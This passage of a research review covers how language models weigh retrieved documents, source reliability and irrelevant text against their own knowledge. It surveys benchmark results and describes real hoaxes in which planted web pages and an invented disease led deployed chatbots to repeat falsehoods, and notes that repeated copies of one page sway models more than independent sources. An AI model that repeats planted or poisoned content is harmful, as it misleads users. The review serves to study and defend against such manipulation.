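| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

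(DeepSeek's figures after its own answer are low partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.)

A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence, so repeating it shouldn't change what the model concludes. Models may be keeping their answers consistent with what they have already written, or the announcement of a disagreement may have alerted them to the conflict. Reminding a model of its answer in the same message as the false sentence had much less effect, and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. But that message did not mention a disagreement, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

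The 99.1% is weak evidence that Claude believed the false sentences. A prompt that states who directed a film and then asks who directed it looks like a reading comprehension exercise. Claude also answered only 52% of the questions correctly without the false sentences, so on nearly half of them there was no correct answer for the false sentence to replace.

Jeripity Venkata's other test, which used 100 questions and two sets of instructions, supports this. When told to use only the document, the models almost always gave the false answer. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%. These three models could evidently still recall their own answers when they repeated the document's. Llama and DeepSeek still gave the false answer 51% and 71% of the time, either because they follow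 such instructions less well or because the document influenced them more.

### Famous facts and changing facts

Once a model had given its own answer, the subject's fame clearly affected whether it kept that answer, except in Gemini. Claude gave up 95% of its answers about obscure subjects and 72% of those about famous ones. Xie and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4, which kept its own answer 80% of the time on the most popular subjects when it was given passages both for and against that answer. These results fit the evidence that repetition in training strengthens a model's knowledge of a fact.

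The choice of false names complicates this explanation. Jeripity Venkata drew each one at random from answers to questions of the same type, so some of the resulting sentences were absurd. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, which first aired in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. A model knows more about famous subjects, so it can more easily detect that a random name does not fit. Some of the effect of fame may therefore come from how implausible the false names were.

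Llama rejected 60 of the false sentences even when they appeared alone. Leaving out those questions reduced the measured effect of fame in Llama by more than half, though it remained significant. This correction probably goes too far. Llama had answered most of the 60 questions correctly by itself, so it may have rejected the false sentences because it had already learned the facts. A better test would use false names that are equally plausible for famous and obscure subjects.

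How often a fact changes may matter as well. Augenstein describes experiments in which documents easily overrode facts that never change, but had less influence on facts that change regularly. The opposite would be better, because a new document about who holds an office may well be more up to date than a model's training, while a document that changes when or where a historical event happened is probably mistaken. Changeability was also a better predictor of a model's resistance than fame in those experiments. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring changeability by the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, but most of the questions in that study concerned facts that don't change.

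### Plausible alternatives

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, directly varied how plausible a conflicting passage was. They started with questions with more than one documented answer, and kept those where a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected another. The plausible conflict was a passage supporting the rejected answer, and the implausible one was a passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to make it absurd. For example, a model might believe that boulders from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible alternative is that the gravity of Mars produced them, and an implausible one is that they come from a dance party.

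The models were instructed to ignore the passage and answer from their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was implausible and 33.7% when it was plausible. Smaller open models showed the same pattern. Adding an explanation of why the passage's answer was correct made them even less likely to keep their own. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept its answer 48% of the time without the explanation and 28% with it.

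These figures do not mean that GPT-5.2 adopted falsehoods two-thirds of the time, because the plausible passages came from real sources and gave real alternative answers. For example, one question asked for the most common occupation in Kodimunai, a fishing village in India. One passage mentioned the many residents who fish, and another mentioned those who work in fields such as IT and medicine. A model that switches from one answer to the other has failed to follow its instructions, but its new answer is not clearly less accurate.

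This may also explain why GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, where it gave the false answer only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. Those false answers were random names, and the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues' prompt had no such warning, and their passages were much more believable.

Plausibility had no consistent effect when the models answered only from the passage. Mistral 7B did better with implausible passages and Qwen2.5-7B with plausible ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its own knowledge, so that knowledge interfered even when the task was to report what the passage stated. The same interference can affect models that grade other models' answers, as they do in many of these experiments. In one case, GPT-4o checked an answer against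 a key stating only that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer matched the key but recommended motor oil, as its source passage did, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided the two main weaknesses of these studies because their documents supported wrong answers and the models demonstrably knew the right ones. They used questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, they chose the most plausible wrong answer and had a model write a document supporting it.

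The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, adopted the document's answer in most cases, but less often on an older benchmark whose claims openly contradict common knowledge. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged those least. For Gemini and two open models, the written reasoning mentioned the conflict much more often than the answer did, so a user who sees only the answer would miss the warning.

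In every model, responses that flagged a conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Detecting the conflict may have helped the model resist the document. But the model could also have flagged the conflict because its answer already contradicted the document and it had to explain why.

### Making the model compare the two answers

If noticing a conflict helps, we could require the model to look for one. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested a prompt with five steps:

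1. State the answer that the document implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare them.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge whether it violates established history or science.
5. Give a final answer.

On 2,250 questions with altered documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly with an ordinary prompt and 78.1% with the five steps. But a plain instruction to override the document when it conflicted with established facts produced about two-thirds of that gain, raising accuracy to 73.5%.

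| Alteration to the document | Ordinary prompt | Plain instruction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 58.4% | 79.3% | 88.0% |
| Logical contradiction | 56.0% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Changed time | 68.8% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Distracting evidence | 68.8% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

Comparing the two answers shows only that they differ, so the fourth step has to determine which is right, by checking whether the document's claim fits what the model takes to be established. This plausibility test should work well on a swapped name that clashes with a familiar fact and badly on a date that is a few years out, which matches the table. It would also count against a true but surprising report, such as news of the Syrian government's fall given to a model trained before it happened.

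In the second step, the model states its "own" answer with the document already in view, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the document may have influenced that answer too. Asking the question in a separate conversation, before any document appears, avoids this. Wu and colleagues did so with GPT-4o and kept whichever answer the model had given a higher probability. On questions where either the model or the document was right, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%. Models are usually more confident when they have a document, so the researchers then compared each probability with others obtained the same way, with or without a document. This raised accuracy to 75.4%, but GPT-4o also rejected correct documents more often (8.5% of the time, up from 2.1%).

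The five steps helped three Claude models less, with gains of 2 to 5 percentage points. Gemini had written the false passages, and the Claude models were already better at resisting them. When Chen and colleagues inserted mistakes into the written steps or cut them short, only Gemini's final answers changed much. In the other models, the steps may explain the answer more than they produce it.

Telling a model to ignore its documents would have been worse than any of these prompts. Gemini answered only 44.7% of the questions correctly without a document, so even the altered documents helped overall.

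### Allowing for how often documents are wrong

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed preference for either source can work everywhere. Suppose a system gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. If a share $\pi$ of its documents are right, always following them earns an average of

$$\pi - (1 - \pi) = 2\pi - 1$$

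points per question. That is 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and −0.5 when only 25% are. If the model's own knowledge is right 60% of the time, always relying on it earns 0.2 in both cases. The better choice depends on $\pi$, which neither rule takes into account.

An alternative is to measure how strongly the document and the model disagree. An existing method called AdaCAD gives the document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Pham Van and Tran found that the disagreement was larger when the document was wrong, so AdaCAD gave wrong documents more influence. Among wrong documents, the disagreement was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions that the model could answer correctly by itself, wrong documents led to a wrong answer 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 70% of the time with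 AdaCAD.

Their own method collects several statements of what the model knows and estimates how reliable each one is. A small trained program then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It learned to do this on data in which a quarter of the documents were right, so its estimates need adjusting for other settings. By Bayes' rule, if $p$ is the original probability of the document's answer, the adjusted probability $p'$ satisfies

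$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{0.25/0.75}.$$

Suppose the program gives the document's answer a probability of 30% and the model's own answer 42%, leaving a 28% chance that both are wrong. An answer with a probability below 50% would lose points on average, so the system should give neither.

| Share of documents that are right | Document's odds multiplied by | Document's answer | Model's own answer | Best response |
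|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3 | 12.5% | 52.5% | Its own answer |
| 25% | 1 | 30% | 42% | No answer |
| 50% | 3 | 56% | 26% | The document's answer |
| 90% | 27 | 92% | 5% | The document's answer |

The same question, model and document can therefore call for three different responses. As the document becomes less likely to be right, the model's own answer becomes more likely (fourth column), because it keeps its 60% share (42 out of 70) of the remaining probability. Pham Van and Tran's formula adjusts only answers that come from the document, so the model's own answer would stay at 42% in every row. In the first row, their system would decline to answer when it should trust the model.

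Even so, the method did well on the researchers' own benchmark, which pairs each question with right, incomplete, wrong and contradictory sets of facts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones was 45.3 with this method and 29.4 with the best existing one. When the researchers set $\pi$ to the true share of right documents, the method beat the best fixed rule by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared as that share approached 100%, where following the document is already the best policy.

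The method did less well on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents were altered, the version using Llama 3.1 8B scored −29.1, so it gave far more wrong answers than right ones. That was better than most of the alternatives, but a method that ignored the document and declined to answer 62% of the questions scored −9.5. On this unfamiliar material, the program gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time. The method also needs a model that knows something about the subject. The Qwen version scored 2.0 on a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law, most of which the model got wrong by itself, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

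Outside a benchmark, somebody has to estimate $\pi$, and a single figure may be misleading. If 95% of the pages that a search tool returns are accurate, the system will nearly always follow them. But someone could publish enough false pages about one obscure product to make most of the pages on it wrong without noticeably changing the overall 95%.

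## Do models give more weight to reliable sources and accurate claims?

Language models often recognise which of two sources is more reliable, but they are much less consistent about giving it more weight. A careful reader would consider who published a claim and how well it fits other evidence, as well as how many documents are right overall. Using only that overall estimate would give an encyclopedia and an anonymous forum the same weight.

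### Thirteen models and 132 news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports about 670,000 trials on 13 models released in 2025 or earlier. In each trial, the model first answered a numerical question. The researchers then told it that a named news site had given some answer and asked, "What do you think now?"

The questions came from trivia and common-sense tests, people's web searches, a long-running survey of American opinion, and World Bank statistics. A program produced each claim by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so about four in five claims were false. It attributed each claim to one of 132 news sites. Half of the sites had high reliability ratings and half had low ones, based on the combined assessments of several organisations. Each half included equal numbers of obscure, moderately popular and very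 popular sites.

Suppose a model answers that Africa has 50 countries. The true number is 54, and the program attributes half of that, 27, to a news site. If the model changes its answer to 40, the size of its update is 10. The claim's improvement $I$ measures how much closer the claim $C$ is to the truth $T$ than the model's first answer $P_1$ was:

$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T| = |50 - 54| - |27 - 54| = -23.$$

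The improvement is negative because the claim is further from the truth than the model's own answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated three scores from such trials:

- Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of a model's updates and the reliability of the sources.
- Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of its updates and the claims' improvement.
- Correct defense is how often a model keeps a right answer after reading a false claim.

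The two correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Here are the scores of six of the models:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |

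No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. When two trials had the same question and claim, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. A site's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability (correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). The researchers suspect that models learn to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness, but both effects are tiny.

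Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment and correct defense, but not better source discernment. GPT-4o scored twice as high on source discernment as the smaller GPT-4o mini, for example, but GPT-5 fell back to about the level of GPT-4o mini. (In the Qwen family, the larger model had worse truth discernment than the smaller one.)

Models gained nothing by trusting reliable sites in this experiment, because the program attributed claims to sites at random and the reliable sites were wrong as often as the others. A model with a low score therefore ignored a sensible rule, but following it would not have made the model more accurate.

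Models can judge a claim only by what they already believe, so how well they tell true claims from false ones depends on how accurate those beliefs are. Across 65 combinations of a model and a set of questions, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the more accurate a model's first answers were, the more likely its later changes were to be towards the truth rather than away from it (a correlation of 0.58).

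The truth discernment scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on a model's first answer. Suppose a model copies every claim it reads. If its first answer is 50 countries, it moves by 4 when the claim is true and by 112 when the claim is 162, and its truth discernment across the five possible claims is −1. If its first answer is 500, its score is 0.6. Models that behave quite differently can therefore both score near zero, and some of the differences between models' scores may come from their first answers. This might explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B have such different scores, although both gave up nearly half of their right answers. Dividing the distance a model moved by the distance between its first answer and the claim would avoid the problem.

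### Asking models to consider the source

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried four longer prompts. One asked the model to rate the source's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering, and to change its answer more for more reliable sources. This raised source discernment, but only to 0.089. Another asked the model whether its original answer had been correct, which improved correct defense. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment.

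The fourth prompt described the task as Bayesian updating, with instructions to treat the source's reliability as the strength of the evidence. It improved source discernment but worsened truth discernment, because the models changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones.

The reliability ratings help explain why source discernment stayed so low. The models' ratings of the sites had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ratings, so they were partly accurate but wrong about some sites. The size of the models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so the updates only partly reflected those ratings.

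The correlation of 0.46 may exaggerate how far models follow their judgments of a site's reliability, because they rated each site after seeing its claim. If a claim seemed absurd, a model could have both rated the site low and rejected the claim for that reason. This would produce a correlation even if the site's reputation had no influence.

### Is a reported claim only hearsay?

The prompts in these trials only stated that a news site had given a certain answer, without showing anything the site had published. A user could have misremembered or invented such a claim. It may be rational to discount it, which would also shrink the difference in weight given to good and bad sources.

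Suppose a question has four options, and one site is right 90% of the time and another 60%. By the formula for testimony, their answers have likelihood ratios of 27 and 4.5, a sixfold difference. If users invent half of their reports of what these sites say by picking an option at random, the ratios of the reports fall to about 4.1 and 2.2, less than a twofold difference.

This objection could explain why the models treated the sites so similarly, but it does not explain why they changed their answers in about half of all trials. A model that gave little weight to hearsay should have kept its own answer most of the time. In 8% of all trials, the models gave up a correct answer.

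Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. One new prompt told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. Another presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 2,000 trials for each prompt, the margin of error was about 0.04, so the test could have missed a small improvement but not a large one.

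I think a stronger excuse is that a news site's reputation rests on its reporting, and may be weak evidence that it has the right figure for pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. The researchers chose news sites because these cover many subjects, but acknowledge that a source can be credible about one subject and not another.

Models do no better on this score when they can read whole documents. *The SMeL Test* measures media literacy, meaning the ability to ignore untrustworthy text. Its researchers had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction. Each document came with a web address, or a note that its source was unknown, and each prompt warned the model to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table shows how often three models from 2024 and 2025 failed when the untrustworthy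 document was fan fiction:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "I don't know" when only the fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose between the fan fiction and the encyclopedia when they disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Write a summary without using the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

When an encyclopedia and fan fiction disagreed, the o3 model almost always preferred the encyclopedia, so it could evidently tell them apart. When given only the fan fiction, o3 repeated its claims nearly every time, despite an instruction not to answer without a trustworthy source. The encyclopedia seems to have helped o3 mainly by giving it another answer to choose.

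The models could also identify the weaker sources when asked. In its written reasoning for one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that fan fiction is not a factual source. It then drafted a vague sentence about grants, which only the fan fiction had mentioned. The final version included the grant programme's invented name. In another test, two news articles disagreed about whether Colin Powell's shirt was yellow or pink. Gemini replied that it didn't know, but said the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

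### When two sources disagree

*Whose Facts Win?* describes a more controlled comparison of sources, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The subjects were invented and both versions were equally plausible, so the models' earlier knowledge didn't favour either.

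The researchers first measured the probability $P(A)$ that a model gave to one version when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probability moved:

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources}).$$

Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Adding the option "Can't be answered" did not change the ranking for most models, and most seldom chose it.

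Repetition could reverse this ranking. The researchers set one government table against social media support for the other version, which they presented in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference | Version the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30 points | Social media |
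| Two users, named together above one table | 6 points | Government |

Repeating the same text swayed the models, but agreement from a second, independent source had almost no effect. This is nearly the opposite of how they should respond, because independent agreement is evidence for a claim and repetition isn't. Someone who wants to mislead a model may therefore be able to do it with several copies of one page instead of several sources.

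Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then finetuned Gemma 3 4B to respond to repeated text as its original version had responded to the same text without repetition. With $f_0$ as the original model, $f$ as the model in training, and $D$ as a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the loss was

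$$L = 0.2\, D\big(f_0(\text{single}),\, f(\text{single})\big) + 0.8\, D\big(f_0(\text{single}),\, f(\text{repeated})\big).$$

The training objective has two terms. The first preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. The training data contained only newspapers and individuals as sources, but the training also worked for government agencies and social media. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table from 45.9 points to 9.6 when the competing table came from a government source.

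Finetuning also weakened the preference it was meant to protect, as the model's preference for a government source over no source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. However, its preference for a government source over social media rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The finetuned model also distinguished less between two users with separate tables and two users above one table. That removes an inconsistency, but it may mean that the model now gives too little weight to genuine agreement as well.

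Deleting duplicate tables would have been simpler here. But copies on the web are often reworded, and software that deletes them without considering the source could discard the more credible version.

### Hints from professors and dogs

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* measures the effect of a source more precisely, by recording how much a short hint changes the probability of a model's answers. The researchers took four-option multiple-choice questions and added the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", where X could be right or wrong. In other versions, they attributed the hint to "my friend" or "my dog". They tested three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. They estimated the probability of each answer by having each model reason through every question 200 to 500 times, with and without the hint.

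On average, a hint from a given source added roughly the same amount to the log-odds of the suggested answer, at least when the answer's original probability was between 10% and 90%. For Qwen, a hint from the dog added 2.4, which raises an answer from 10% to 55%, or from 50% to 92%. A hint from the professor added 3.9, which raises an answer from 10% to 84%. The other three options mostly kept the same probabilities relative to each other.

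A Bayesian response would have the same form but would be much smaller. An increase of 2.4 would be right for a source that picks the correct option 79% of the time, and a dog is unlikely to be that accurate.

The size of the effect also varied from question to question. The researchers described it as

$$\Delta = \alpha_s + \eta_{q,i},$$

where $\alpha_s$ depends on the source and $\eta_{q,i}$ depends on the question and the suggested answer. The second term was largely the same for every source. In Qwen, the effects of the dog and the friend on different questions had a correlation of 0.86. Knowing how two sources affected a question therefore helped the researchers to predict the effect of a third.

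The researchers next told Qwen and Gemma how often an "independent predictor" was correct, and that it chose at random among the wrong options otherwise. The testimony formula then gives the right change in log-odds exactly:

| Stated accuracy | Correct change | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
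| 75% | +2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.4 | +2.1 |

Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the predictor's answer in every case, even when the predictor was no better than guessing or always wrong. Qwen gave about the right weight to a predictor that was right 95% of the time, but this may be a coincidence, since it gave too much weight to all the less accurate ones. Gemma barely distinguished between good and bad predictors, and gave the best ones too little weight.

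These models could follow a plain denial. When the hint said the professor thought the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models seem to have failed to work out what a low accuracy implies. They responded less to a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", but it still raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by about 0.4 in both models. When the hint appeared in a retrieved web page, a warning not to rely on the page roughly halved the hint's effect.

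Such small models may reason too poorly to use the stated accuracy. The researchers propose another cause, which would apply to models of any size. Developers often train models by rewarding some answers while penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If training gives a reward $R$ whenever the model picks the suggested answer, and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy is to multiply the original probability of that answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescale. This adds the same amount, $R/\beta$, to the answer's log-odds whatever the source. Raters who prefer answers that agree with the user could produce such a reward unintentionally.

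This calculation compares a model before and after training, while the experiments compared a trained model with and without a hint. To connect the two, the researchers split the measured effect into three parts:

$$\Delta = A + B - C.$$

$A$ is the hint's effect before training, $B$ is how much training raises the suggested answer when the hint is present, and $C$ is how much training raises it without the hint. A second experiment trained a very small model on an artificial task with one informative and one uninformative source, and rewarded it equally for following either. The model learned to follow the uninformative source too, and the effect was roughly constant, as in the language models.

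The experiment shows only that rewards could cause this behaviour, because the researchers had no record of how developers had trained the three language models. The researchers also chose when to stop training the small model partly because its results resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

Other models have done better when the prompt showed a source's record instead of stating a percentage. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) described an invented village where two people forecast each week whether the river would be high or low. A log showed that one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various statements were to be true.

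For new river forecasts, support from the better forecaster raised the ratings by 16 to 41 points more than support from the other, who was right half the time. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the difference should be about 40 points, because the second forecaster's support provides no information. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close (41 and 38 points), while GPT-5 reached only 19.

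Five of the models also gave more weight to the better forecaster on the natural causes of other events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, by 18 to 30 points. For spiritual causes, such as the spirits of a burial ground, the difference was at most 6 points. Most of these models initially rated the spiritual claims as almost certainly false, so a source had little room to change their answers. When Guan had the models answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the gap between natural and spiritual causes closed in Qwen but remained in the other four. These models apparently weighted a source by whether its record was relevant to the claim, which a single reliability rating for a news site can't reflect.

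### Text that makes no claim

A model can also become more likely to accept a falsehood after reading text that never mentions it. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked five open models to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy. All five were more likely to accept the claims after reading a passage about an unrelated everyday activity. The average increase ranged from about 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the claim.

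The passages might have made the models more inclined to accept any statement. Zheng and colleagues checked this with true statements about wind energy, and found that acceptance of these rose by 14 points less than acceptance of the false ones. But the models already accepted the true statements about 89% of the time, so there was little room for an increase. If reading a passage doubled the odds that a model accepts any statement, acceptance of a true statement would rise from 89% to 94%, while acceptance of a false one that started at 30% would rise to 46%. Much of the difference could therefore come from a general shift towards acceptance. Comparing changes in log-odds instead of percentages would help to separate this shift from any effect specific to the false statements.

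Another of their experiments had a definite right answer. A shopper wanted the cheapest charger that met a list of requirements, including an output of at least 65 watts. One charger cost A$49 and met them all, while the other cost A$44 but supplied only 60 watts. Some prompts also included reviews of the packaging, the labels or the tone of customer service, none of which were relevant to the requirements.

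Across 24 such choices, favourable reviews of the wrong product raised its probability by 19 points on average, and critical reviews raised it by 17. Which product the reviews were about mattered far more than whether they praised it. This fits the results for repeated tables and useless hints, where mentioning an answer also made it more likely, whatever the quality of the evidence.

Zheng and colleagues tested three closed models on everyday decisions, though not on the false claims or the product choices. One decision was whether to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets before using it on all eighty. Before deciding, the models read an account of how new procedures had worked out at unrelated organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41% of the time without an account, 1% after an account of failures and 83% after an account of successes. The choices of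 GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna also shifted in both directions. The decisions had no correct answer, and a cautious person might reasonably learn from other people's failures. But the accounts stated that they did not establish conditions anywhere else, so changes this large are hard to justify.

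## How easily are deployed systems misled?

In most of these experiments, researchers put the false or irrelevant text directly in front of the model. Someone who wants to mislead a commercial chatbot usually can't do that. They have to publish the falsehood where a search tool will fetch it, where a developer will collect it for training, or where another AI system will pass it on. For a chatbot that searches the web and does not already hold the falsehood, the chance of success is roughly

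$$P(\text{repeats}) = P(\text{search fetches the page}) \times P(\text{repeats} \mid \text{fetched}).$$

Laboratory studies of knowledge conflicts measure only the second factor. In reported cases from the web, the first seems to matter at least as much.

### Planted web pages

In 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website ranking the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. The other entries were invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Google's Gemini repeated the text almost word for word, both in its app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's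 search results, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may not have found the page yet.

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo asked the question, Google's summary stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it called Germain's title fake and linked to the original article and to later coverage of the hoax.

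The chatbots stopped repeating the hot dog claim, but this is weak evidence of a general fix. Germain had also published a ranking of hula-hooping traffic police, with made-up officers, and Google's summary repeated it when the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation. By then, several articles had exposed the hot dog story, while the hula-hooping story had received much less attention. The chatbots may have dropped the hot dog claim because the web now contained the truth about it, rather than because they had become better at judging a single page.

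A competitor, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article claiming victory at a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain's explanation is that several pages mentioned the original claim by then, including a BBC article that repeated it to debunk it. If this is right, even a correction can help a false claim by adding another page that mentions it. This would fit the experiments in which repeated copies of a table swayed models more than independent agreement did.

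Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it cited a company's own ranking that put itself first. Gizmodo lists searches for hair transplant clinics in Turkey and for gold investment accounts whose results came directly from press releases. A model's training data probably contains little about which Turkish clinic is best, so the model has little information to weigh against a press release.

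In 2026, Google changed its rules. Its spam policy now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" in its search engine.

Google's policy groups such attempts with older tricks for raising a page's ranking. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Gizmodo reported in May that sites that break these rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This acts on the first factor in the formula by making a planted page less likely to reach the model, but a model that does receive the page is just as likely to believe it.

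### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly gives people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed) about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". One paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

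By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the made-up disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. The preprint server hosting the two fake papers about the disease later took them down, but other researchers had already cited them. One citation, in a peer-reviewed journal, presented bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave chatbots a respectable source for it.

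How readily the chatbots brought up bixonimania depended on the question. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes giving them only the symptoms. They suggested bixonimania only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, which is a sensible order for a rare disease. A user who asked about bixonimania by name skipped these alternatives.

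Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show students how text from the web gets into a model's training data, but the chatbots more likely found the posts and preprints through live search. Their answers came at most a few months after the first posts, which is very little time for a developer to collect text, train a model on it and release the result. Four documents are also far fewer than any training experiment has needed to plant a claim.

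### Claims that fill a gap

Nobody had written about the hot dog championship, the hula-hooping police or bixonimania before the hoaxes. Gizmodo notes that Google's record of searches for hot dog-eating tech journalists was a flat line. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject that reliable sources barely cover. A data void raises both factors in the formula, because the planted page has no competitors in the search results and the model has learned nothing that contradicts it.

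False claims about well-covered subjects may also mislead deployed systems. Few people have tried to plant one, because hoaxers choose harmless inventions for ethical reasons. But early AI Overviews recommended putting glue in pizza cheese and eating at least one small rock a day, both of which contradict common knowledge. In the laboratory, Luo and colleagues found that a believable document usually overrode a correct answer the model could demonstrably give without it. Well-covered subjects may be protected mostly because accurate pages outrank false ones.

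### The Pravda network

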